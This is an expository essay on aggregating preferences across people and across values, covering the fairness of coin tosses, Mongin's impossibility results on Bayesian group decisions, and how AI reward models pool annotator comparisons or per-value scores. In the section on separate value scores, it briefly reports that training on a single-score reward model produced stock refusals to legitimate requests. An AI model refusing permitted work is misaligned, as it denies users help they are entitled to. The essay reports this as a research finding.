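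Diamond's argument about fairness doesn't carry over from people to values. Person 2 has a claim to the kidney and can object to never having had a chance, but frankness is only a value, so choosing warmth over it wrongs nobody. The combination of qualities in a single response matters to the reader, and after the coin toss the response is still either cold or evasive. If the reader wants a balance, a response that scores 4 on both values is better than the coin toss. The ex post order ranks that response higher, by 4 to 0, while the ex ante order ranks the coin toss higher, by 5 to 4.

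Being unsure of one's value weights doesn't justify flipping a coin either, because under expected utility a lottery is never better than its best possible result. Randomizing over many responses does provide variety, but so would alternating on a fixed schedule.

A lottery between values can be fair when each value represents a different person. If person 1 cares only about frankness, person 2 cares only about warmth, and both must accept the same response, then tossing a coin to choose between the values gives each person an equal chance of getting the response they prefer.

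### Random policies for AI

An AI's policy can work like Diamond's coin. If one group of users prefers response A and another prefers B, a policy that chooses each response half the time gives both groups their preferred response half the time. When the groups are the same size, this satisfies as many people on average as always giving A. When they are unequal, randomizing satisfies fewer people on average than always giving the majority's preferred response. If 60% prefer A, always giving A satisfies 60% of users, an even coin satisfies 50%, and a policy that gives A 60% of the time satisfies 52%.

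Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains a system on several rewards at once, has two criteria that correspond to the two orders. If $R_i$ is the total reward for group $i$ and $f$ is the rule for combining groups, the system can maximize either

$$f\big(\mathbb{E}[R_1], \dots, \mathbb{E}[R_n]\big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[f(R_1, \dots, R_n)\big].$$

Researchers call the first "scalarized expected returns" and the second "expected scalarized returns". The two are equal when $f$ is a weighted sum. When $f$ is the minimum, they can recommend different policies. Suppose a third response, C, is a compromise worth 0.4 to each group:

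| Policy | Expected rewards | Minimum of the expected rewards | Expected minimum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B at random | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always C | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Taking the expectation of each reward and then combining the results selects the random policy, while combining the rewards for each response and then taking the expectation selects the compromise. The second criterion never gives a reason to randomize a single response, because the average of $f$ over several responses can't exceed its value for the best one. The fairness argument for random policies therefore depends on the first criterion, at least when each choice stands alone.

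In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) also start from expected rewards, ranking policies for each person by the total reward that person can expect. They use only these rankings because a sum of rewards would depend on the arbitrary scale of each person's reward function. They represent each policy, including random ones, by how often it takes each action in each state, and measure how much a person likes a policy by the share of all policies that the person likes less.

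One of their rules gives each coalition veto power in proportion to its size. A coalition of 60%, for example, can block a policy if its members all prefer slightly more than 40% of all policies to that one. When A and B are the only responses, the possible policies form a line from "always A" to "always B". If 60% of people prefer A, they can block any policy that gives A noticeably less than 60% of the time, and the other 40% can block any that gives it noticeably more. Only policies within a small tolerance of 60–40 survive, so the rule leads to a proportional lottery.

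Because people rank policies by expected reward, such rules ignore how the luck of one group relates to the luck of another. This matters when the same people use a system repeatedly. Suppose two groups both receive the responses to two prompts, and each group gets a reward of 1 whenever the system chooses the response it prefers:

| Policy | Expected totals | Minimum of the expected totals | Expected minimum total |
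|---|---|---|---|
| Toss once and favor the same group twice | 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss separately for each prompt | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Take turns | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second criterion now favors taking turns. Over 100 prompts, separate tosses come close to this result, since the less fortunate group can expect its preferred response about 46 times, so the policy is fair in its results as well as its chances. But if the system took the minimum for each prompt separately and then added these up, all three policies would score 0. A developer therefore has to decide over what period to add rewards before comparing groups.

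Taking turns requires a record of whose turn it is, just as Epstein and Segal's group has to remember that it has already tossed the coin. A Markovian reward leaves out that record unless the state includes each group's running total. Alamdari and colleagues cite earlier reinforcement learning research in which fairness depends on the history of actions.

Chatbot responses also differ from kidneys because giving one to person 1 doesn't use it up. A system can often show both responses, or let a dissatisfied user ask again, which gives that user a second toss without taking anything from anyone else. If the user's group is known, the system can give each group the response it prefers. The argument for a lottery is strongest when one response has to serve everybody and no acceptable compromise exists.

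## Mongin's results: unanimity for opposing reasons

Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's coin both take for granted that everyone agrees on the probabilities. People often don't. Two members of a city council may both want less traffic but disagree about whether a toll would reduce it. In a theory that Leonard Savage published in 1954, each person has their own probabilities for the possible states of the world as well as their own utilities for outcomes. If option $f$ leads to outcome $f(s)$ in state $s$, person $i$ values it at

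$$U_i(f) = \sum_s p_i(s)\, u_i(f(s)).$$

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes a hypothetical duel between two gentlemen who agree to fight at dawn, although either could back down. Each gives winning a utility of 1, no duel a utility of 0 and dying a utility of −5. Each believes that he is at least 85% likely to win. At 85%, the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 to each man, so both prefer to fight. But a man with these utilities should fight only if his chance of winning exceeds five in six. That can't be true of both men, so at least one of them is wrong about his chances.

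One can combine the two men's views before or after calculating expected utility. Averaging their expected utilities gives the duel 0.10, which is better than no duel. Averaging their beliefs and utilities separately first gives each man a 50% chance of winning and either death an average utility of −2, so the duel scores −2, which is worse than no duel. In *Bayesian group agents and two modes of aggregation*, Risse distinguishes the same two methods and notes that both have problematic implications.

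### Why one person has to dictate

Suppose that the group, like its members, must rank options by expected utility, with one probability for each state and one utility for each outcome, and must also respect the Pareto principle. The economist Philippe Mongin proved in articles from 1995 and 1998 that if people's beliefs and tastes are diverse enough, only a dictatorship meets both requirements. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser had found a similar impossibility in 1979 for groups that aggregate beliefs and values separately.

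In the two-person case, respecting unanimity makes the group's expected utility a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The weights are $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the subscript 0 denotes the group.

1. Take two options that differ only in state $s$, where one leads to outcome $x$ and the other to $y$. Let $d_i$ be the utility of $x$ minus the utility of $y$ for person $i$. Then $p_0(s)\,d_0 = a_1 p_1(s)\,d_1 + a_2 p_2(s)\,d_2$.
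2. Everyone's probabilities sum to one, so adding over all states gives $d_0 = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2$.
3. Now choose $x$ and $y$ so that person 2 is indifferent between them and person 1 is not. Since $d_2 = 0$, the two equations give $a_1 p_0(s)\,d_1 = a_1 p_1(s)\,d_1$. Unless $a_1$ is zero, the group's probabilities must equal person 1's.
4. By the same reasoning, unless $a_2$ is zero, the group's probabilities must equal person 2's. If the two people have different probabilities, one of them has no weight.

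Expected utility requires each of the group's numbers to be a probability times a utility, but adding two people's products generally doesn't give another product of that kind. The same obstacle arises with weights and scores, where an average of products differs from a product of averages.

The third step requires a pair of outcomes between which only one person has a preference. If outcomes can include lotteries with known chances, such a pair exists unless one person's utility is a multiple of the other's plus a constant. For example, the second gentleman is indifferent between no duel and a die roll that makes him the winner on five faces and the loser on one, but the first gentleman values that die roll at −4.

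For larger groups, Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, separates the conditions on beliefs from those on tastes:

- If nobody's probabilities are a weighted sum of other people's (linear independence), one member's utilities become the group's.
- If nobody's utilities are a weighted sum of other people's plus a constant (affine independence), one member's probabilities become the group's.
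- If both conditions hold, the same member supplies both.

The weights in these sums may be negative. A stronger Pareto principle requires the group to prefer an option whenever someone does and nobody has the opposite preference. This rules out even dictatorship, because the group is indifferent between two options whenever the dictator is, even if everyone else prefers the same one.

If everyone has the same probabilities, the group can add utilities, as Harsanyi did. If everyone has the same utilities, it can average probabilities. Mongin (1993), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, notes that other solutions may exist when the independence conditions fail. Suppose a group of four contains one person for each combination of two beliefs, $p$ and $p'$, and two utility functions, $u$ and $u'$. The sum of their four products is

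$$pu + pu' + p'u + p'u' = (p + p')(u + u').$$

This group can average beliefs and utilities separately and still respect every unanimous preference, because its members' beliefs are unrelated to their tastes. The duelists' beliefs and tastes are closely related, since each man expects the result he wants.

One could also relax the demand for expected utility by letting the group's utility for an outcome depend on the state. The group can then add its members' expected utilities. In the duel, it would count each man's interests mostly in the state where he expects to win. Mongin thinks this gives up too much, because many probabilities then fit the group's ranking and none can be identified as its belief. He also tries a theory that recovers the probabilities from hypothetical choices, but partial forms of dictatorship return. Replacing expected utility with another rule that evaluates outcomes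 state by state doesn't help either. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, considers a much wider class of rules and finds that groups with diverse tastes can satisfy the stronger Pareto principle only if all members maximize expected utility and have the same beliefs.

### Spurious unanimity

This leaves the Pareto principle. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) argues that the principle is wrong even apart from the impossibility theorem. He calls unanimity spurious when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it.

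His argument concerns an observer who ranks options on the group's behalf. The observer needs reasons for the ranking, and a bare preference isn't a reason. It may express only a taste, or go against the person's own welfare, as when a smoker prefers to keep smoking. So the observer has to look at people's reasons. If these conflict, the observer could side with one person or find a way to arbitrate, but the Pareto principle gives no basis for either. The shared preference therefore doesn't bind the observer. It doesn't follow that the observer should choose the other option. Gilboa and colleagues likewise say only that the two men's agreement can't justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

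Spurious unanimity is easy to produce. Suppose person 1 thinks an event likely, person 2 thinks it unlikely, and they rank two outcomes oppositely. Both will accept a bet that brings about person 1's favorite outcome if the event happens and person 2's favorite if it doesn't. Mongin shows that in Savage's theory, where one can divide events as finely as one likes, there are infinitely many such cases if two people's beliefs differ at all and they rank at least one pair of outcomes oppositely.

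### Respecting unanimity only where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues keep the part of the Pareto principle that seems safe. They call an option a *lottery* if everyone agrees on the probabilities of its outcomes, and require the group to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. In their version of Savage's theory, a group meets this condition exactly when its utilities and its probabilities are each a weighted sum of its members'.

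The result about utilities is Harsanyi's. The result about probabilities is more surprising, because the condition applies only where people's beliefs agree. Suppose everyone gives some event a probability of one half. They are indifferent between getting $x$ if it happens and $y$ if it doesn't, and getting $y$ if it happens and $x$ if it doesn't. The group must also be indifferent, so it must give the event a probability of one half too. The proof builds on this to show that the group's probability for any event, including events people disagree about, is a weighted sum of their probabilities, with the same weights for every event.

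A person need not have the same weight in both sums. A group could rely mostly on experts for probabilities and count everyone's tastes equally. With equal weights in both, the duel gets the −2 calculated above. The decision analyst Howard Raiffa had described a similar case in 1968. Every expert in it prefers one option, but the average probabilities and average utilities favor another, and Raiffa thought the averages were right.

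Mongin and Pivato object that averaging probabilities can waste information. In their example, Alice and Bob start with the same beliefs about three states and the same utilities. Alice then privately learns that state 3 is false, and Bob privately learns that state 1 is false:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of option $f$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility of option $g$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
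| Shared starting probabilities | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Alice's new probabilities | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Bob's new probabilities | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Alice and Bob both prefer $f$, which they value at 0.96, to $g$, which they value at 0.04. They agree that state 2 has a probability of 4%, and the utilities of both options depend only on whether state 2 is true. So even the restricted principle requires the group to prefer $f$, and every weighted average of their probabilities gives state 2 a probability of 4%. But together, Alice and Bob have ruled out the other two states, so state 2 is certain and $g$ is better. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) adds that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the restricted principle also knows which states each person has ruled out, and could pool that information instead.

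Mongin and Pivato's own solution distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. In a duel, a coin toss for the first shot would be an objective source, and the question of who shoots better would be a subjective one. They require the group to respect unanimity about final outcomes, and about prospects in which only the objective uncertainty remains. Along with some conditions on how people and the group rank prospects, this leads to

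$$W = \sum_s p_0(s) \sum_o q(o) \sum_i r_i\, u_i(x_{iso}),$$

where $x_{iso}$ is what person $i$ gets if the subjective state is $s$ and the objective state is $o$. Everybody shares the probabilities $q$ for the objective source. People can disagree about the subjective source, and the group has its own probabilities $p_0$ for it. If the group also had to respect unanimity about the subjective source, everyone would need the same beliefs about that too.

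No formula connects $p_0$ to the members' beliefs, so the group can work out that state 2 is certain. But the conditions also allow it to reject a belief that all its members share, even if they have good evidence and the group has none. Anyone who uses this solution still needs a method for forming the group's beliefs.

### Near agreement and vague beliefs

Even a slight disagreement about which probability distribution is most plausible can force a group to ignore someone. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows people to take many distributions seriously and to find some more plausible than others. A person judges one option at least as good as another only if it does well enough under every distribution, with a lower bar for less plausible ones. If tastes are diverse, the Pareto principle allows every member to have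 positive weight only if there is a distribution that all of them find *most* plausible.

This applies to groups that want to respect unanimity without exception. If the duelists each thought they had a 51% chance of winning, the average of their expected utilities would be −1.94, and averaging beliefs and utilities separately would again give −2. The difference is 0.06, compared with 2.10 when each man is 85% confident. Near agreement therefore helps a lot if the group can tolerate small violations of the Pareto principle, as in Nascimento's version of Harsanyi's theorem.

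Spurious unanimity can also arise when people share the same vague beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider two politicians, Ann and Bob, who compare a reform with the status quo. Both think the probability of state A could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The reform gives Ann 30 in state A and −70 in state B, and gives Bob the reverse. The status quo gives both 0. Neither can conclude that the status quo is at least as good, because the reform would be worth 10 to Ann if the probability of state A were 80%, and 10 to Bob if it were 20%.

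If the group has to withhold every judgment that all its members withhold, it can't conclude that the status quo is at least as good, even though the reform's average utility is −20 in both states. Kurata and Nakamura therefore apply the rule only to comparisons where people have the same tastes over the relevant outcomes. Under this narrower rule, for every combination of beliefs that its members find plausible, the group must also find some weighted average of those beliefs plausible.

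### Weights in place of probabilities

The formula for expected utility has the same form as the formula for an overall judgment in a score table. States correspond to values, probabilities to value weights, and utilities to scores. The next table compares the duel with the example of responses A and B. Each cell multiplies a probability or weight by the advantage of the duel over no duel, or of A over B:

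| | If person 1 wins | If person 2 wins | Frankness | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.85 × 1 | 0.15 × (−5) | 0.8 × 2 | 0.2 × (−6) |
| Person 2 | 0.15 × (−5) | 0.85 × 1 | 0.2 × (−6) | 0.8 × 2 |
| Separate averages | 0.5 × (−2) | 0.5 × (−2) | 0.5 × (−2) | 0.5 × (−2) |

In both cases, each person's cells add up to a small positive number, but the separate averages add up to −2. Each person therefore prefers the duel in one case and response A in the other, and their agreement on A is arithmetically the same as the agreement to fight.

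The impossibility corresponds to the earlier result that a group can't both follow its members' overall judgments and pool every value by the same rule unless everyone with any influence gives the values the same weights. When scores can vary freely, each person's scores provide comparisons that matter only to that person, so this version needs no separate condition on tastes.

The parallel is weaker in other ways. Pooling by the same rule in every state makes sense because an outcome is usually worth the same to a person whichever state brought it about. There is no similar reason to give person 1 the same say on frankness as on warmth. Letting people's say vary by value corresponds to letting the group's utility depend on the state. Mongin objected to state-dependent utility because it leaves the group without identifiable beliefs, but a group that only has to choose a response doesn't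 need identifiable weights.

The averaging theorem of Gilboa and colleagues doesn't apply to a short list of values, because it relies on dividing events finely. When the only values are frankness and warmth, the two people disagree about the weight of each. The restricted principle would then cover only options that each person scores equally on both values, and any choice of group weights would satisfy it. So the theorem doesn't support averaging these people's weights.

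The duel and the score table also differ in which part can be wrong. In the duel, it is the probability, which corresponds to the weight. Only one man survives, and the result counts against the loser's confidence. In a score table, the part that can be wrong is more likely to be the score, since all the values apply to a response at once and no later event shows that frankness deserved a weight of 0.5.

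### Whether weights and scores can be wrong

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, use this distinction to explain why people accept some agreements and distrust others. Trade between people with different tastes is fine, because tastes can't be wrong, but trade that rests on incompatible beliefs suggests that at least one party is mistaken. They therefore count a unanimous preference only if there is a single belief that would lead everyone to that preference if they all held it.

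The duel fails this test because no single probability makes both men want to fight. Response A also fails if we replace beliefs with weights, because person 1's scores favor it only if the weight of frankness is above 0.75, and person 2's only if that weight is below 0.25. But requiring shared weights makes sense only if weights are like beliefs. If they are like tastes, A resembles a trade in which each side gets what it wants.

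The best case for overriding the two people relies on their scores. Person 1 gives A an 8 for frankness and person 2 gives it a 2. If frankness is a fact about the response, they can't both be right. Suppose that they learned the true scores and kept their own weights. Whether they would still want A depends on who was right:

| Whose scores are correct | A's lead for person 1 | A's lead for person 2 |
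|---|---|---|
| Person 1's, on both values | 0.4 | −4.4 |
| Person 2's, on both values | −4.4 | 0.4 |
| Each person's, on the value they care about more | 2 | 2 |
| Each person's, on the value they care about less | −6 | −6 |
| The average, on both values | −2 | −2 |

Both would still prefer A in only one of these five cases, the one where caring about a value makes people better judges of it. In the last case, both would switch to B without changing their weights. A group that picks B for this reason is predicting what its members would want if they knew more, not forcing compromise weights on them.

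The case for deferring to them assumes instead that the scores report each person's own experience. If A strikes person 1 as frank and person 2 as warm because they are different readers, then neither has made a mistake, and both will be happier with A. Choosing B would leave both worse off by their own standards, on the basis of pooled scores that describe neither person's experience.

Mongin would not defer to a shared preference even when all the facts are clear. In one of his examples, a bridge is certain to destroy a poor country's traditional way of life and to make life more convenient for the poor. The people he calls cynics want the first result and dislike the second, while the "sentimentalists" feel the opposite way. Each group thinks the result it wants outweighs the other, so both support the bridge. Mongin holds that the observer must decide whether each result is good or bad,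 and that the shared preference can't settle this.

His argument is convincing for an observer who has to give public reasons, like the court that had to state which condition for liability had failed, but less so for a group that only needs to choose. Both sides know what they are getting, and refusing to build the bridge would disappoint everyone to avoid endorsing one side's reasons. Mongin also doesn't argue for the alternative. If the observer turns to averaging, that is also an arbitration principle, and neither side has agreed to it.

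Mongin acknowledges that whether unanimity counts as spurious also depends on how finely one describes people's reasons. If each reader of A and B has a separate version of frankness and warmth, as before, the readers no longer disagree about scores. That redescription is reasonable if "frank" means "frank to me", but it would handle accuracy poorly, because a date or a dosage isn't correct for one reader and wrong for another.

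For a value like accuracy, there is a good argument for settling the scores before each person applies their own weights. Suppose the first value in the example were accuracy instead of frankness, with the same numbers, and warmth still depended on how a response strikes each reader. Averaging only the accuracy scores makes person 1 prefer B by 2.8, while person 2 still prefers A by 1.2. The spurious agreement becomes a real disagreement, and B wins by an average of 0.8. If a fact-check instead confirmed person 1's accuracy scores, both people would prefer A, by 0.4 and 2 respectively. Checking the facts can therefore change the result more reliably than any rule for averaging.

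Averaging factual scores has the same weakness that Mongin and Pivato found in averaging beliefs. Suppose two people check different halves of an answer, each finds one error, and each takes two points off a perfect 10. Their average is 8, although someone who knew about both errors would give it a 6. Mongin notes that people who tell one another their conclusions may revise them, so letting raters see one another's reasons could help more than a better formula. As with premise-based voting, pooling first is better only if there is a truth to find.

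Weights are harder to classify. Some depend on factual beliefs. A person may give accuracy little weight when judging answers about cooking because they think a wrong cooking time does no harm, and evidence about food poisoning could change their mind. In an organization with an agreed purpose, a member can also be wrong about how much a criterion contributes to that purpose. In both cases it makes sense to pool what people know before settling the weights.

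Other weights express what a person cares about once the facts are clear. Someone who believes in objective moral truths may think these weights can be wrong too, for instance when a person gives no weight to cruelty. Even then, the average is a good estimate only if people's moral errors tend to cancel out, and nobody has an independent check like the outcome of a duel. If there are no such truths, a person who prefers frankness to warmth hasn't made an error that averaging could correct.

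## Reward models built from pooled comparisons or per-value scores

Every reward model combines judgments across people and across values at some stage. When annotators (the people who judge responses for a developer) pick the better of two whole responses, each one weighs values such as frankness and warmth against each other. If they rate only safety, someone else has to decide how much safety counts relative to other values.

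### Pooled comparisons

The standard method pools comparisons from many annotators and fits one reward function $r$ to them, usually with the Bradley–Terry model from 1952. In this model, the chance that response $x$ beats response $y$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If one option's reward is higher by 1, its chance is about 73%. Fitting finds the rewards that make the observed choices most likely.

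In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found substantial variation in the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries. When annotators disagree like this, fitting a reward model to their pooled comparisons works as a voting rule. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) point out that this happens even when developers mean to stay neutral about how to combine people's preferences.

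The rule is a version of the Borda count, named after the 18th-century mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. Take one prompt, and let $D$ be the distribution from which the developer draws responses to compare. A response's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random response from $D$:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big].$$

Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for an ideal case, in which we know what share of people prefer each response to each other one, and any response can receive any reward. If the best fit $r^*$ is finite, it ranks the responses exactly by their Borda scores. The proof is short:

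1. At the best fit, no small change to the reward of $y$ can improve the fit. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\sigma(r^*(y) - r^*(z))] = \text{Borda}(y)$. The predicted average win rate of $y$ therefore equals its actual one.
2. The left side depends on $y$ only through $r^*(y)$, and it rises when $r^*(y)$ rises.
3. A response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

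The equation in step 1 goes back to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

### Three rules and three winners

Suppose seven people judge three responses overall from 0 to 10, and always pick the response they judge better:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four people | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Each of two people | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| One person | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Average judgment | 4.6 | 4.7 | 5.1 |
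| Average win rate against the other two | 57% | 64% | 29% |
| Fitted reward, with C set to 0 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0 |

C has the highest average because one person likes it far more than the others. The comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another, so C gets the lowest reward. B gets the highest, although four of the seven people prefer A to B. The fitted model predicts that B would beat A 55% of the time, because one number for each response can't reproduce all three win rates.

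B ranks first only because C was included; if the developer had compared only A and B, A would have received the higher reward. This is a practical problem because developers usually sample responses from a language model, which may give the same answer in several wordings. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies. Somebody still has to decide which responses count as close.

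Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so it now comes first. Keeping only the majority's choice discards the size of each majority as well as the strength of each person's preference, so a 4–3 split counts as much as a unanimous vote.

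All of this is still people-first aggregation, and in the ideal case the fit satisfies the Pareto principle. If everyone prefers A to B, each person also prefers A to anything they rank below B, so A has a higher win rate than B. The two people who scored responses on frankness and warmth would both pick A, so A would get the higher reward.

### What comparisons cannot recover

More data would not recover how strong people's preferences are. Noise in real choices helps a little, because someone with a slight preference will sometimes pick the other response, but very different groups can still produce the same win rate. Suppose each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own judgments as rewards. If everyone is indifferent between A and B, each response wins half the time. Each also wins half the time if a quarter of the people prefer B by 5 points and the rest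 prefer A by about 0.7, even though B's average reward is then 0.74 points higher.

Halpern and colleagues report a bound by Gölz and colleagues on how far the Borda winner can fall short of the best response. Judgments run from 0 to 1, and $\eta$ measures how reliably people pick the response they judge better. For large $\eta$, the best response can be worth about $\eta$ times as much on average as the Borda winner. The ratio may be able to go higher, but no higher than a constant multiple of $\eta^2$. No rule that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a ratio below about $\eta/2$. The bound gets worse as people become more reliable, because the choices of someone who always picks the response they judge better don't show how strongly they prefer it.

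Training can then magnify a small lead. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the fitted rewards differ by 0.41. In the usual setup, training multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, where $r$ is the response's fitted reward and $\beta$ controls how far the policy may move. If A and B start out equally likely, the policy picks A 60% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 98% of the time with $\beta = 10$. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if the policy can move without limit, even the barest majority gets its preferred response every time.

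### One formula for every response

In practice, a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it can't set each response's reward independently. In 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues studied the simplest restriction, a linear reward, which multiplies fixed numerical features of a response by learned weights and adds them up. According to Micha's summary in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2025), they found that a linear reward fitted by Bradley–Terry, or by any of a broad family of similar methods, can violate the Pareto principle.

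A linear reward fit to pooled comparisons can rank one response above another that everyone prefers. In one example, length is the only feature, and response B has one paragraph, A has two and C has eleven. Three people rank them A, B, C, and two rank them C, A, B, so everyone prefers A to B. A linear reward either rises or falls with length, so it can produce only two of the six possible rankings. Each pair pulls the length weight by its net votes times the difference in length. A's 5–0 win over B pulls toward longer responses by 5 × 1 = 5. C's 3–2 losses to A and B pull toward shorter ones by 1 × 9 = 9 and 1 × 10 = 10. The fit therefore penalizes length and ranks B above A, although a linear reward that favored length would have matched the unanimous preference.

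The fit also fails pairwise majority consistency, which requires the reward to follow the majority on every pair whenever some reward function in the allowed class can do so. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top, trying responses in order of how many majority contests they win. It accepts a response only if some linear reward can place it there while respecting every unanimous preference. The rule can fail to produce a ranking if no linear reward respects every unanimous preference, so Ge and colleagues assume that each person's own ranking is linear in the features.

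Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption and ask how far a reward has to depart from linearity. They add a correction to each response's reward and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies both conditions. If majority preferences form a cycle, they discard enough of those preferences to break it, but never a unanimous one. The corrections can't be applied to new responses, so a second version of the method also penalizes the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong on its own, and then uses only the linear part.

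They tested this on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups debating public issues. Each trial used 500 questions. For each question, five people had ranked four statements, and a language model turned every statement into 768 features. The table gives the share of preferences that each linear reward reversed:

| | Bradley–Terry | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous preferences | 2.24% | 0.44% |
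| Other majority preferences | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

Part of the improvement comes from changing the goal. The Borda count isn't designed to follow every majority, so some of the 22.71% would remain even without the linear restriction. The unanimous preferences are the fairer test, and the error rate on them fell by four fifths. The rewards were also fitted to these preferences, so the results show what a linear reward can express, not how well it would score new responses.

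Many reward models also train the features themselves, which makes them more flexible. But Hollender and Kraiczy found that the failures persist for polynomial rewards of limited degree. A people-first signal can therefore satisfy the Pareto principle while the reward function fitted to that signal violates it.

### A separate score for each value

A developer can also train one reward model for each value and combine the results. Averaging annotators' judgments within each value and then applying the same weights for everyone is values-first aggregation. In most designs, the developer picks the weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for engineers, suggests starting with 2 for safety, 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for format, on the grounds that harmful content is much worse than a mediocre answer. With these weights, a gain of two points in helpfulness offsets a loss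 of one point in safety. The guide therefore lists safer options, such as maximizing helpfulness only among responses above a safety threshold.

For one common training method, the guide recommends rescaling each reward within the group of responses sampled for a prompt. This stops the reward with the widest range from dominating, but it also makes the effective weights vary between prompts. Suppose the rescaling divides each reward by its standard deviation, which for safety is 0.1 on one prompt and 1 on another. A point of safety then counts ten times as much on the first prompt, though nobody decided it should. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) also rescales safety and helpfulness separately, but treats safety as the primary objective when it combines them.

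OpenAI used a product instead of a sum to train GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe two reward models that each give a number from 0 to 1. One measures helpfulness, $h$, and the other measures compliance with OpenAI's content policy, $s$. The final reward is

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A severe violation has $s = 0$, so greater helpfulness can't raise its reward. Otherwise, halving the safety score cancels out doubling the helpfulness score. OpenAI sets this trade-off by choosing the formula and sets the safety standard by writing the policy. The helpfulness score is also a combination, since a response can score highly by doing what the user asked or by offering safe alternatives and a clear explanation of a refusal.

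Multiplying pooled scores does less harm here than in the earlier example of interacting values, because the safety score measures compliance with one written policy rather than each person's sense of what is safe.

Not every developer fixes the weights in advance. The Decoder reported that in the GPT-4 era, OpenAI learned the weights for a set of safety rules from a small collection of prompts whose ideal type of response was known. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a method that lets whoever deploys a model choose the weights afterward, for instance to favor engagement while keeping accuracy within a narrow band.

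Learning the weights from people's overall choices may not restore the people-first result, because pooling may already have removed the covariance between people's weights and scores. *Pragma-VL* (2026) compares several reward models for systems that handle images and text. One of them first learns separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, then freezes these and learns how to turn them into an overall preference. In the frankness and warmth example, response A has pooled scores of 5 and 5, and B has 7 and 7, but both people choose A. No positive weights can reproduce that choice, so the last step could match it only by treating higher scores as worse.

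Separate scores still have practical advantages. In the *Pragma-VL* comparison, training on a reward model with a single overall score produced stock refusals to both harmful and legitimate requests. Separate scores also let a developer have specialists judge safety or accuracy.

### Rubrics written by a crowd

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response to a particular prompt. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a research project at OpenAI, asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four responses to each prompt they saw. They also rated six rubric criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. To score a response, *CoVal* multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, adds up the results for the criteria the response meets, and divides the total by the highest achievable score.

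This is values-first aggregation, but the order matters little here. The ratings work like value weights, and one shared label records whether a response meets a criterion, so people differ only in their weights. If everyone had rated every criterion and the formula had used plain averages, adding up each person's ratings first would have produced the same ranking of responses.

The fourth root and the missing ratings do make a difference. Only the person who added a criterion rated it, so if they gave it a 10, it counts for 10. A criterion that 16 people rated at 5 on average also counts for 10, because the average is multiplied by the fourth root of 16, which is 2. Adding up each person's ratings, counting unseen criteria as zero, would give 10 and 80.

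Hitzig and colleagues also compared the rubric scores with a people-first ranking, built by averaging each response's position across participants. With complete rankings, this is the Borda count again. In the original study, the two methods agreed on 61% of pairs of responses, where chance would give 50%. In a follow-up with 982 people, 140 prompts and new responses, they agreed on 75%. The figures aren't directly comparable because the responses in the two studies differed in number and variety. The remaining disagreement also can't be attributed to order alone, since a rubric may leave out something that mattered to people, and a participant may not accept the label that says a response met a criterion.

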